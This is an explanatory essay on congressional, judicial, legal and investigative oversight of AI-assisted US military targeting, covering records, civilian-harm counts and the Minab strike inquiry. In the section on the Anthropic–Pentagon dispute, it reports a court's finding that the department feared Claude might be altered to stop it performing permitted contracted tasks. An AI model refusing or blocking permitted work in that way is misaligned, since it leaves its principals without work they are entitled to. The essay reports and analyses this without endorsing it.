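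Suppose a committee's staff want to review 100 strikes. Secrecy rules let them open 30 of the files, and only a third of all files contain enough detail to reconstruct what the AI contributed. The staff can fully assess about ten strikes. With access to every file, they could assess 33. If every file had enough detail but access stayed the same, they could assess 30. To assess all 100, they need both full access and detailed records.

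Alan Rozenshtein, who interviewed Deeks, objected that people are black boxes too, since they often give false reasons for their actions without realising it. Deeks replied that Congress can question an official and, if the answers seem unreasonable, keep asking. But an inspector can test a model in ways that are impossible with an officer, by running it on 10,000 old cases or by changing one fact in a case to see whether the ranking changes.

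The second premise is therefore stronger for individual decisions, such as why the software selected a particular house, than for general performance. An overseer can ask how often a neural network is wrong near schools without understanding how it works. If the military has measured that error rate, the main obstacle is ordinary secrecy, and if it hasn't, Congress could insist on a test. Deeks herself suggests that Congress could withhold money from a system until it reaches a set level of accuracy.

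### Deeks's remedies and Patel's doubts

Deeks's main proposal is a statute modelled on the US law on covert action. The president would personally approve very high-risk uses of AI, on the advice of several agencies and their lawyers, and would notify Congress. If Congress could not agree on such a law, it could still require regular reports, as it does for offensive cyber operations. Deeks also proposes creating a permanent Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with its own expert staff, and having several agencies review high-risk tools.

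Other checks would come from outside the federal government. Allies often know something about the tools the US military uses, and they can refuse to cooperate if they consider a tool unlawful. Deeks also counts on technology companies and on whistleblowers inside them.

Patel, who co-directs the Brennan Center's national security programme, welcomes reporting to Congress but doubts that the covert-action model fits. Covert-action reporting laws are designed for separate, identifiable actions, while an AI system that supports commanders may run continuously. She also asks what Congress should receive, and whether its members and staff could evaluate it.

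The first problem seems solvable. A president could approve a system for a stated use, because no president could sensibly approve 340 targets a day. The Pentagon would have to notify Congress again whenever it replaced the model, lowered the threshold for nominating a target or connected the software to a weapon. Congress could receive a quarterly table of error rates, minutes of human review per target and warnings that commanders overrode, instead of every nomination. The table would be short enough to read and would show whether anything had changed.

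Patel proposes more disclosure. Congress has already required the government to review important opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for release, and the public has learned a good deal about long-secret programmes from the published parts. She wants similar reviews for AI and public summaries of agencies' inventories of high-impact systems. She also wants internal oversight offices to have minimum staffing and direct communication with the relevant committees, and she supports Deeks's idea of an independent expert board with access to secrets.

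These ideas relied partly on arrangements that have since weakened. The inventories came from the 2024 memorandum, which the White House has rescinded. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the suggested model for the new board, had already lost its quorum in January 2025, when the president dismissed three members. A law can also go unenforced, but a new president cannot revoke it alone, which is a good reason to prefer Deeks's statute to another memorandum.

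### The case for secrecy

Disclosing intelligence can get people killed. Suppose an official defends the warehouse strike in the earlier example by revealing that someone saw missile parts there on a Tuesday night. The enemy can look up who was on duty that night and arrest them all. Even if the informant escapes, other people will be less willing to talk. Small details can be enough to expose a source because an enemy can combine them with what it already knows.

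Publishing a model's weaknesses can also make it much less useful. Suppose an enemy has 100 missile launchers and keeps 20 of them under nets. A model finds 90 per cent of the uncovered launchers and 30 per cent of the covered ones, or 78 in all. If a public report gives both rates, the enemy can buy nets for the other 80. The model will then find only 30 launchers, and the 48 more that it misses may fire on a city.

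This is a strong argument against telling the public everything, but a weaker one against telling a cleared inspector. Each additional reader still adds some risk. If every reader has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking a document in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 2 per cent with 20 readers and 39 per cent with 500. It therefore makes sense to give the most sensitive files to a small, well-qualified group and to publish less specific information, such as an overall detection rate of 78 per cent, which does not show how nets affect detection.

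The 2009 executive order on classified information forbids officials to classify anything to conceal lawbreaking or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. But when officials classify an error, the same file usually also contains a genuine secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell which of the two the officials are protecting.

### What each overseer can see and do

American overseers differ in what they may read, what they understand and what they can make the military do.

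| Overseer | Access to secrets | Relevant expertise | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Secret briefings, the most sensitive for only a few members | Defence policy; few AI specialists | Laws, budgets, hearings, subpoenas |
| Government Accountability Office | Broad, but weaker for intelligence | Audits of programmes and technology | Public reports and recommendations |
| Inspectors general | Most of their own department's records | Contracts, procedures, misconduct | Investigations and recommendations |
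| Military lawyers | The target file, within their clearance | Law of war; rarely software | Advice to commanders |
| Courts | What the parties file, sometimes in private | General law | Binding orders |
| Whistleblowers | What they see at work | Often detailed knowledge of the system | Reporting or disclosure |

#### Congress

Congress has more power than the other overseers, but its open hearings have mostly produced general statements. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 30 April 2026, Pete Hegseth said AI offered an advantage in "targeting cycles, you name it", according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing* records another hearing that year with Emil Michael and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's technology and AI chiefs, and the head of its innovation unit. Stanley's written statement to Congress in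 May gave figures for speed and the number of targets but no error rate. Lawmakers have also demanded the unpublished report on the Minab strike.

Committees may learn more in secret sessions, but members cannot freely discuss what they learn in public. A senator who learned of a worrying error rate could press for a change in the law but might not be able to tell voters why it was necessary.

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. James McGovern, a Democrat, and Chris Smith, a Republican, are its co-chairs. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses:

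- Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA
- Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance
- Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch
- Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston

The commission asked witnesses to discuss gaps in governance and what policymakers could do about them. Witnesses warned that a person's approval may not amount to control, because AI is doing more to identify and recommend targets and leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A useful rule would therefore have to ensure that the person approving has enough time and information, not just require a signature.

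The hearing put these concerns on the public record, but the commission cannot act on bills, and no Pentagon official was on the witness list. Nobody present could have been made to explain how long officers had spent on each target in Iran. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) listed questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. The armed services committees are the natural place to ask these questions because they write the Pentagon's annual policy bill.

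#### The defence authorisation bills

That bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), sets defence policy and authorises spending. Earlier acts dealt mainly with autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal year 2025, for example, requires periodic reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Those reports would not normally cover a program that only ranks targets.

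The proposals for fiscal year 2027 go further. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares several bills that senators introduced in May and June 2026 with the NDAA versions that the House and Senate were considering in July. Four sections are most relevant here.

| Section | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Senate 1647 | Commanders or operators able to supervise, intervene in and stop the use of force; tests in realistic conditions; a collection of incident records |
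| Senate 1653 | A clear and accountable human chain of command for every use of force |
| House 1502 | A programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems |
| House 1524 | An updated weapons directive that also covers AI which recommends or materially influences decisions on force |

House section 1524 would cover target-ranking software, which Directive 3000.09 does not. It also calls for auditability and traceability. Senate section 1647 also covers AI used in targeting, and divides systems into two tiers by how much human judgement each requires. It also calls for training people to question and override the software's output.

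The incident records would be useful only if the definition of an incident covered more than software malfunctions. If Maven merely retrieved and ranked the outdated Minab entry, an engineer could report that the software had worked properly, and the strike would not appear in the records. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring an entry whenever AI contributed to a strike that harmed civilians.

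Just Security found other gaps in the Senate bills. None systematically requires an assessment of how an AI system might harm civilians, and the bills barely address AI's role in the early development of targets. They also do not specify how much time and information a person needs to exercise real judgement. A commander who approved 1,000 target nominations in a day could probably satisfy a rule that required only the ability to intervene.

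Some of the original bills contained requirements that would be easier to check. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require tests with a realistic number of civilians present. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would allow the defense secretary to waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons only if, among other things, their error rate was no higher than a trained person's. The Senate's NDAA removed the waiver, which makes the ban stricter but also removes the error-rate comparison. A similar error-rate standard for target nominations would give auditors something definite to measure.

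The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill on 16 June, and the House passed its own on 22 July. On 8 December 2026 the committee's leaders released a negotiated text, which both chambers still had to pass and the president had to sign (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). The table shows what lawmakers proposed in the summer, not what the law requires, because negotiators can rewrite or drop any section. The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section on the deputy directors of the Pentagon's test office and the availability of its annual reports. The section could help after the 2025 cuts to the office, since Congress relies on those reports for independent test results.

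#### Auditors and inspectors general

The GAO has a general legal right to agencies' records, and its auditors can hold clearances. It can normally sue an agency that withholds records, but not if the records concern activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Its 2020 report on the MARS database shows that it can still examine intelligence systems when the agency cooperates.

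The GAO has obtained a broad but incomplete picture of the Pentagon's AI projects. In 2022 it reported at least 685, not counting classified ones. According to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), the unclassified total had reportedly passed 800 by 2023, and the military's AI inventories are secret. The public therefore has a count of the unclassified projects but no list of them, and the uncounted classified projects probably include some of those closest to targeting.

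The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department and can see much more. In January 2022 the office published an evaluation of how well officials had monitored the contracts for Project Maven, which showed that an inspector could get access to the programme. But an evaluation of contracts is a check on whether the government managed its suppliers properly, and a well-managed contract can still produce a model that confuses missiles with water tanks.

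Inspectors have limited independence in military intelligence. The defense secretary can stop an inquiry that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence if national security requires it, although Congress must then be told. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A new inspector may be just as capable but will know that they could also be dismissed without warning.

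#### Military lawyers

Unlike most overseers, military lawyers are close enough to a strike to prevent it. Under Directive 3000.09, they must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before troops use it. Decision-support software does not normally get this review, so a lawyer may first encounter it on the day of a strike, when its recommendation is already on the screen.

Deeks wants lawyers to help at the start, when engineers choose the data and decide what the system should produce. She doubts this usually happens, partly because the government buys so many tools from companies. Patel notes in her summary of the book that lawyers will also find it hard to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it.

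Even a simple rule is hard to turn into software. Deeks describes an experiment in which Lisa Shay and colleagues asked 52 programmers to write code that enforced a speed limit, using real driving data. One group followed the letter of the law, another followed its intent, and a third worked from detailed specifications. Their programs issued very different numbers of tickets to the same drivers. The programmers had to decide, for instance, whether three seconds of speeding counted and whether two offences close together were one violation or two.

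A rule such as "do not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive" leaves a lot to decide. If engineers make those decisions without a lawyer, they are in effect interpreting the law of war, and the lawyer who later reads the result may not know they did so.

Lawyers also need to be able to give unwelcome advice. Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force in February 2025 and said he did not want lawyers to be "roadblocks". He may have wanted faster decisions, but a junior lawyer with 30 seconds to question a target could reasonably take this as a warning not to object.

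#### Courts and information requests

The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to request federal records, but officials may withhold properly classified information, trade secrets and material that another law protects. Records on a targeting system could fall under all three exemptions.

Freedom of Information Act requests work better for records of policy advice on military AI than for records of how targets are selected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for the records of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the government on military AI. In December 2019, a federal judge ruled that the commission had to comply with the act.

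In other lawsuits, the government can claim the state secrets privilege, asking the judge to exclude evidence because disclosing it would harm national security. If the suit cannot continue without that evidence, the judge dismisses the case.

Two journalists tested this after coming to believe they were on an American kill list. One was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. In 2015 The Intercept had published leaked National Security Agency slides about SKYNET, a program that used phone records to find people who behaved like al-Qaeda couriers. Zaidan, whose work involved meeting militants, was among its highest-ranked results.

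The judge dismissed Zaidan's claims in 2018 because a high score did not show that the government had put him on a list of people to kill. The other journalist, an American named Bilal Abdul Kareem, got further because he had survived several air strikes in Syria. The judge dismissed his case in 2019 under the state secrets privilege, and an appeals court later held that he had not plausibly shown that the strikes were American or aimed at him. Neither man learned whether he had been a target. A person wrongly nominated as a target by software today would also need secret evidence to show that their case should go ahead.

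Court cases can still reveal information by accident. In June 2026 Stanley's office gave a sworn declaration in a lawsuit against xAI, which makes Grok. According to Just Security, the declaration stated that Grok had contributed to work in Maven that helped deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the Iran war. This is better evidence than an anonymous quotation because lying under oath is a crime. But it does not show whether Grok summarised reports, ranked targets or did something less important.

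#### Whistleblowers

The SKYNET slides came from Edward Snowden, a contractor who leaked many secret files in 2013. They included error rates, which no public hearing on Maven has produced. At a setting that missed half of the known couriers, the best version of the program wrongly flagged 0.008 per cent of other phone users. On a network with 55 million users, that would be about 4,400 people, probably far more than the number of real couriers. The slides also showed that the test used only seven known couriers.

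The officers who described Lavender to +972 Magazine revealed its reported 90 per cent accuracy and the 20-second reviews of its targets. Whistleblowers are valuable because they know which questions to ask. But they also choose what to reveal, and readers usually cannot check what they left out. Snowden's leak included material unrelated to citizens' rights, and officials argued that the leak had helped adversaries avoid surveillance.

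A 1998 law lets American intelligence staff take an "urgent concern" to the congressional intelligence committees, normally through an inspector general. This protects secrets better than leaking, but it works only if the employee trusts the inspector general and can recognise a problem. An analyst who sees one bad nomination may not know that the system makes the same mistake 50 times a week.

### Arrangements in other countries

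In the Netherlands, a standing committee of experts, the CTIVD, reviews the civilian and military intelligence services. Its staff can search the services' systems directly instead of guessing which documents to request. The committee publishes its findings and puts secret details in a separate annex. It is a good model for checking the records behind a nomination, but its remit does not extend to a commander's decision to strike.

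Britain's House of Lords set up a temporary committee on AI in weapon systems in 2023. It questioned ministers and experts, mostly in public, and recommended that the government adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, which the government declined to do. The inquiry produced a thorough public discussion, but a temporary committee cannot follow a system through years of updates.

Ireland already has something like the joint committee that Deeks proposes. In April 2026, its parliament's Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence held a hearing on defence, security and cybersecurity, where a speaker called for a treaty on autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, *Opening Statement to Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Members of such a committee can build knowledge from one inquiry to the next. But Ireland is neutral and has small armed forces, so its committee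 has not had to get secret error rates from a military at war, which is the hardest part of Deeks's problem.

### What suppliers can and cannot see

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can check its customers' requests for misuse, but it may see very little on a classified military network. Most of its employees have no clearance, and those who do may lack access to the relevant compartment. Another company may also stand between the supplier and the user, as Palantir did when Claude ran inside Maven. Anthropic's chief executive did not know whether the company's software had played any part in the Minab strike.

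Many AI systems are proprietary, and Toh and Ayoub question whether even the Pentagon gets the data it needs to examine them and monitor their performance. Suppose a model confuses ambulances with military trucks because its training images contained few ambulances. The army may have no right to inspect the training data when it discovers the mistake, and the supplier, which could find the cause, may never hear about it. They could fix the problem if the contract let the army report errors without revealing secrets and required the supplier to investigate them.

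### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also try to limit what the military does with their products. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in military operations in 2024. Early in 2026 it insisted on the right to use AI for any lawful purpose. Anthropic objected that its products might then be used for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the demand.

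On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth also said that its services could continue for up to six months. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* describes this delay as hard to reconcile with the immediate ban. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that the Pentagon quickly signed an agreement with OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use".

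Two lawsuits followed because Hegseth had used two different laws, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). A federal court in California suspended one designation in March. In April the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other while it considered the case. The court weighed a financial loss for one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

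The two courts then reached opposite results. On 27 August the California judge, Rita Lin, set aside the first designation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Lin found the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI.

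On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks that the department considered necessary and allowed under the contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

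The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about control. Thayer (2026), writing for a conservative think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander needs to know before a battle whether the software will work. It would also be odd for an unelected private company to decide which lawful operations a country may carry out.

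A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, as the Pentagon did within days. Labelling Anthropic a security risk goes much further and may discourage other suppliers from objecting. That would weaken one of the outside checks Deeks relies on. In 2025, Patel doubted that AI companies would restrain the government, since they were pushing it to use more AI. Anthropic did try, but a competitor accepted the terms it had refused.

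Deeks had warned that opaque AI would make it harder for judges to check the government. At the hearing in May, two judges treated that opacity as a reason to accept the government's decision. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She and Katsas suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the supplier were enough to justify treating it as a risk.

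Neither court had to decide whether Claude was good at helping to choose targets, and even a complete victory would not let Anthropic see what happens on a classified network. If a contract required human review of a model's target suggestions and an officer approved 500 of them in an hour, the supplier would probably find out only if somebody told it. The supplier could learn more if a few of its employees with security clearances checked a sample of the logs, or if the military regularly reported how many recommendations its staff had rejected and how long each review had taken.

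## Investigating a strike afterwards

Logs that could help a supplier find faults would also help the military's investigators work out, after a strike, what the software showed and what people did about it. US forces normally assess the damage to the target and whether civilians were harmed, but neither assessment is mainly about AI.

### Damage assessments and civilian harm assessments

Battle damage assessment has three stages, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which summarises a CNN report. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all available satellite images and other intelligence to establish what happened and how the strike affected the wider operation. Only this third stage is likely to reveal that officers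 chose the wrong building.

A civilian harm assessment usually starts with a report that civilians have died or lost property. The report may come from troops, relatives, journalists or a monitoring group. The Department of Defense instruction *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) requires staff to begin promptly and judge whether civilian harm more likely than not occurred. A commander can also order a fuller investigation into how it happened.

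Staff often make this judgement from a distance. Amnesty International found that, as far as it could tell, US Africa Command did no investigations on the ground in Somalia (The Intercept, 2019). Aerial video can show a burning car but may not show who was inside.

### The records an inquiry needs

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped find targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed a civilian, and his family received a letter of condolence.

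Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, reports the military's response when asked whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then added that there was "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. The second answer removes most of the first's value as evidence, because if nobody recorded when AI contributed, investigators would find no indication of it whether or not AI had been used.

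The spokesperson may not have had access to the right files. But Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and reports that investigators have not examined the technology used to choose the target. To do that, they would need at least four records.

| Record | What it shows | The problem without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data snapshot | The entries, images and reports the software could read at the time | Someone may have corrected the database since the strike |
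| Model version and settings | Which software produced the output | A newer model may give a different answer |
| Output shown | The ranking, score, summary and warnings on the screen | The software may have held a warning that the reviewer never saw |
| Reviewer's actions | Which files the reviewer opened, for how long, and which warnings they dismissed | An approval looks the same after 20 seconds or two hours |

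With all four, an investigator can repeat the nomination and change one thing at a time. If changing a site's entry from "naval base" to "school" takes it off the target list, the wrong entry probably caused the nomination. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the investigator might run each version 100 times and compare how often the site is nominated.

Storage is not a serious obstacle. If each file took 50 megabytes, 1,000 nominations a day would fill about 18 terabytes in a year, which fits on one large hard drive. Drone video takes up much more space, but a file could link to footage stored elsewhere, as long as the military keeps that footage. Security is a bigger concern, because an archive of the intelligence behind every strike would be very valuable to a spy. The military could keep each record in its original compartment and make the logs hard to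 alter.

Some existing rules support keeping these records. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions adequately, and the Pentagon's 2020 principles for AI call for auditable methods and data sources. Under ODNI's Directive 505, whose status is uncertain, intelligence agencies should keep inputs traceable to outputs where practicable. These rules are general, and none lists the four records or sets a period for keeping them after a strike. The military's internal procedures may contain a more specific rule. Senator Kelly's bill on targeting records would have made the duty explicit.

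### Why past strikes are a poor measure of accuracy

Even with perfect records, the number of confirmed mistakes would not show how often the software is wrong. Suppose a system produces 1,200 target nominations. Reviewers reject 200, 150 of them correctly, and the army attacks the other 1,000. Of those strikes, 50 hit the wrong target, and inquiries find only 10 of these mistakes.

| What it measures | Count | Error rate |
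|---|---|---|
| Strikes that inquiries confirm as wrong | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
| Strikes that were actually wrong | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| Nominations that were actually wrong | 200 of 1,200 | 17% |

The official error rate would be 1 per cent. A commander who mistook this for the software's error rate might decide to use fewer reviewers, even though reviewers had stopped three-quarters of the software's mistakes. The reviewers also rejected 50 real targets, but nobody would learn this because armies do not normally investigate places they decided not to attack.

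The official rate can also improve because inquiries get worse. If investigators lost half their staff and found only five of the 50 wrong strikes, the rate would fall from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

The share of civilian harm that the United States acknowledges varies widely. Airwars calculates that the United States acknowledged about 3 per cent of the lowest estimates of civilian harm in the battle of Deir Ezzor in Syria, compared with over a third of the alleged casualties in the battle of Mosul in Iraq. For Somalia since 2007, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths, while US forces confirm five.

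The Pentagon has to publish an annual report on civilian casualties, which few other militaries do. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) compares the latest report with Airwars' own records of the 2025 bombing campaign in Yemen. Airwars documented at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents. The Pentagon accepted three incidents, with 5, 80 and 68 deaths. That is at most a tenth of the incidents but about two-thirds of Airwars' minimum death toll. Large incidents are harder to overlook, so official records probably miss many of the small ones.

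All three cases reached the military through Airwars. Press attention can matter too. The US-led coalition twice dismissed reports of civilian deaths in a strike in Syria on 18 March 2019, and reopened its assessment only after widespread coverage. Outside monitors can be wrong, and in one of the Yemen incidents the Pentagon accepted more deaths than Airwars had first counted.

Civilian deaths are also an imperfect measure of targeting errors. An accurate strike on a real missile store can kill people next door, and US forces meant to attack the port in Yemen where 80 people died. A mistaken strike on an empty furniture warehouse may kill nobody and never lead to a complaint.

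Even official casualty figures are becoming unavailable for some wars. Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026). The command had acknowledged 106 air strikes in Somalia in 2026 by 3 December.

### Civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven

The main outside attempt to compare civilian harm before and after the introduction of military AI also concerns Somalia. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), which Airwars and The Intercept published together in November, uses Airwars' records of alleged US strikes there. According to Katrina Manson's book, Maven's computer vision reached Baledogle airbase, where US special forces had a base, in December 2017. The study compares the two years before that with the two years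 after. The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the last row is derived from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
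| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. One or two especially deadly incidents could account for the other 19 deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly nine in 64 to about 31 in 153, but with numbers this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

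The rules for strikes changed in the same period. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which gave commanders more freedom to attack. Before that, they needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Donald Bolduc, who commanded US special operations forces in Africa until June 2017, said the old standard required more evidence before a strike, including from informants, video and intercepts (The War Horse). The administration also let more junior commanders approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role.

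These changes could explain the whole increase without Maven. They also make the comparison less clear, because about eight of the 24 months before Maven came after the March 2017 decision. A month-by-month count might show whether the rise began in the spring or in December, but the earlier period averaged fewer than three strikes a month, so the pattern would be hard to see.

Maven could still have contributed to the rise in strikes. It was meant to find more targets faster, so strikes would be expected to rise if it worked. Its early models did badly in unfamiliar terrain, but Somalia may not have been unfamiliar to them, because engineers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

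Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The study fairly concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, but its data also don't show that Maven increased it. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians, but proving this would require the same undisclosed information. With a list of the strikes that used Maven, researchers could compare them with other strikes from the same months, though they would also have to check whether commanders used Maven mostly in harder cases.

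### The Barisha strike

In one case, the study connects Maven to a particular attack. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was on his way home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press.

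According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. His friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after the broadcaster NPR investigated, but never released the results.

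Maven seems to have correctly detected a vehicle, so this detection would count as a success in a test of its accuracy. If Barakat's account is correct, the mistake was a commander's judgement, made during a dangerous raid, that the people inside were a threat. But without the detection, he might never have considered attacking the vehicle. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book, so until then Barakat and the journalists who took up his case could not have known to ask about it.

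### What happened to the Minab inquiry

The Minab strike received far more attention, but the inquiry into it has also remained secret. By 12 March 2026, the military had opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, according to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Investigators planned to interview everyone involved, from the planners to the people who carried out the attack.

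A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted its findings in April. An official told CNN that the delay since then was because the mistakes went back years and the causes needed further examination. KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that the inquiry was in its final stages in June.

By early July, military leaders had still not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, although it almost always comes immediately after a notable strike. One of CNN's sources said the DIA's review could not run at the same time as the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. That assessment angered Hegseth and the White House, and the agency's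 director later lost his job.

Both reasons may have played a part. Investigators can reasonably want to stop witnesses from comparing accounts, but that does not explain why analysts could not study satellite images for four months. DIA analysts started such a review without a request in 2025, and the dismissal may make them less willing to do so again.

On 13 July more than two dozen senators, led by the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, asked for the findings within a week. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that the senators wanted an unclassified version for the public, a briefing for Congress and a plan to prevent another such mistake. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was still under way. The senators' letter had no legal force, and Congress would have needed a subpoena to compel an answer.

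Officials' accounts were hard to reconcile. Admiral Cooper told Congress in May that the case was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. On 24 June President Trump said of the strike, "I don't think it was us."

In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) summarises that account. By early December, more than nine months after the strike, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had released the report. Secrecy can justify removing a source's name or an image, but an election date does not affect whether a source is in danger, so if Bloomberg's account is right, at least part of the delay was political.

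### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

Few specialists remain to assess the other strikes of the Iran war. The Department of Defense's 2022 *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* created teams to assess harm, staff to study where civilians live and work, and red teams to challenge mistaken target identifications. By October 2024 the department had filled nearly all of the 166 new posts, according to CIVIC (2024), a group that works to protect civilians in war.

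The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress requires the Pentagon to maintain, shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the remaining nine may not investigate major incidents such as Minab, and that Central Command's team was down to one person.

The Pentagon also lost a tool for connecting reports when the Army stopped funding a database, due to open in October 2025, that would have stored reports of civilian harm in a standard form. In May 2026 Cooper said that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. He knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from the 13,629 munitions used. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran since the war began, so the low official number reflects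 how little the military investigates more than how accurate its targeting was.

Even submitting evidence can be difficult. When Airwars tried to send Southern Command its records of civilian casualties from the January 2026 attack on Venezuela, it learned that the command had no procedure for receiving them. The Pentagon told Airwars to send the material to the centre with nine staff.

The DoD Inspector General (2026) concluded that the department may not be following its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Just Security calls this a violation of the law. The Pentagon's policy chief did not accept that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance.

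The programme also had problems before the cuts. The inspector general found that hiring was slow and that the steering committee did not assign responsibility for each task until December 2024. None of the plan's 11 objectives was complete by the end of September 2025, although seven had been mostly complete in February. Restoring the lost posts would therefore fix only some of the programme's problems.

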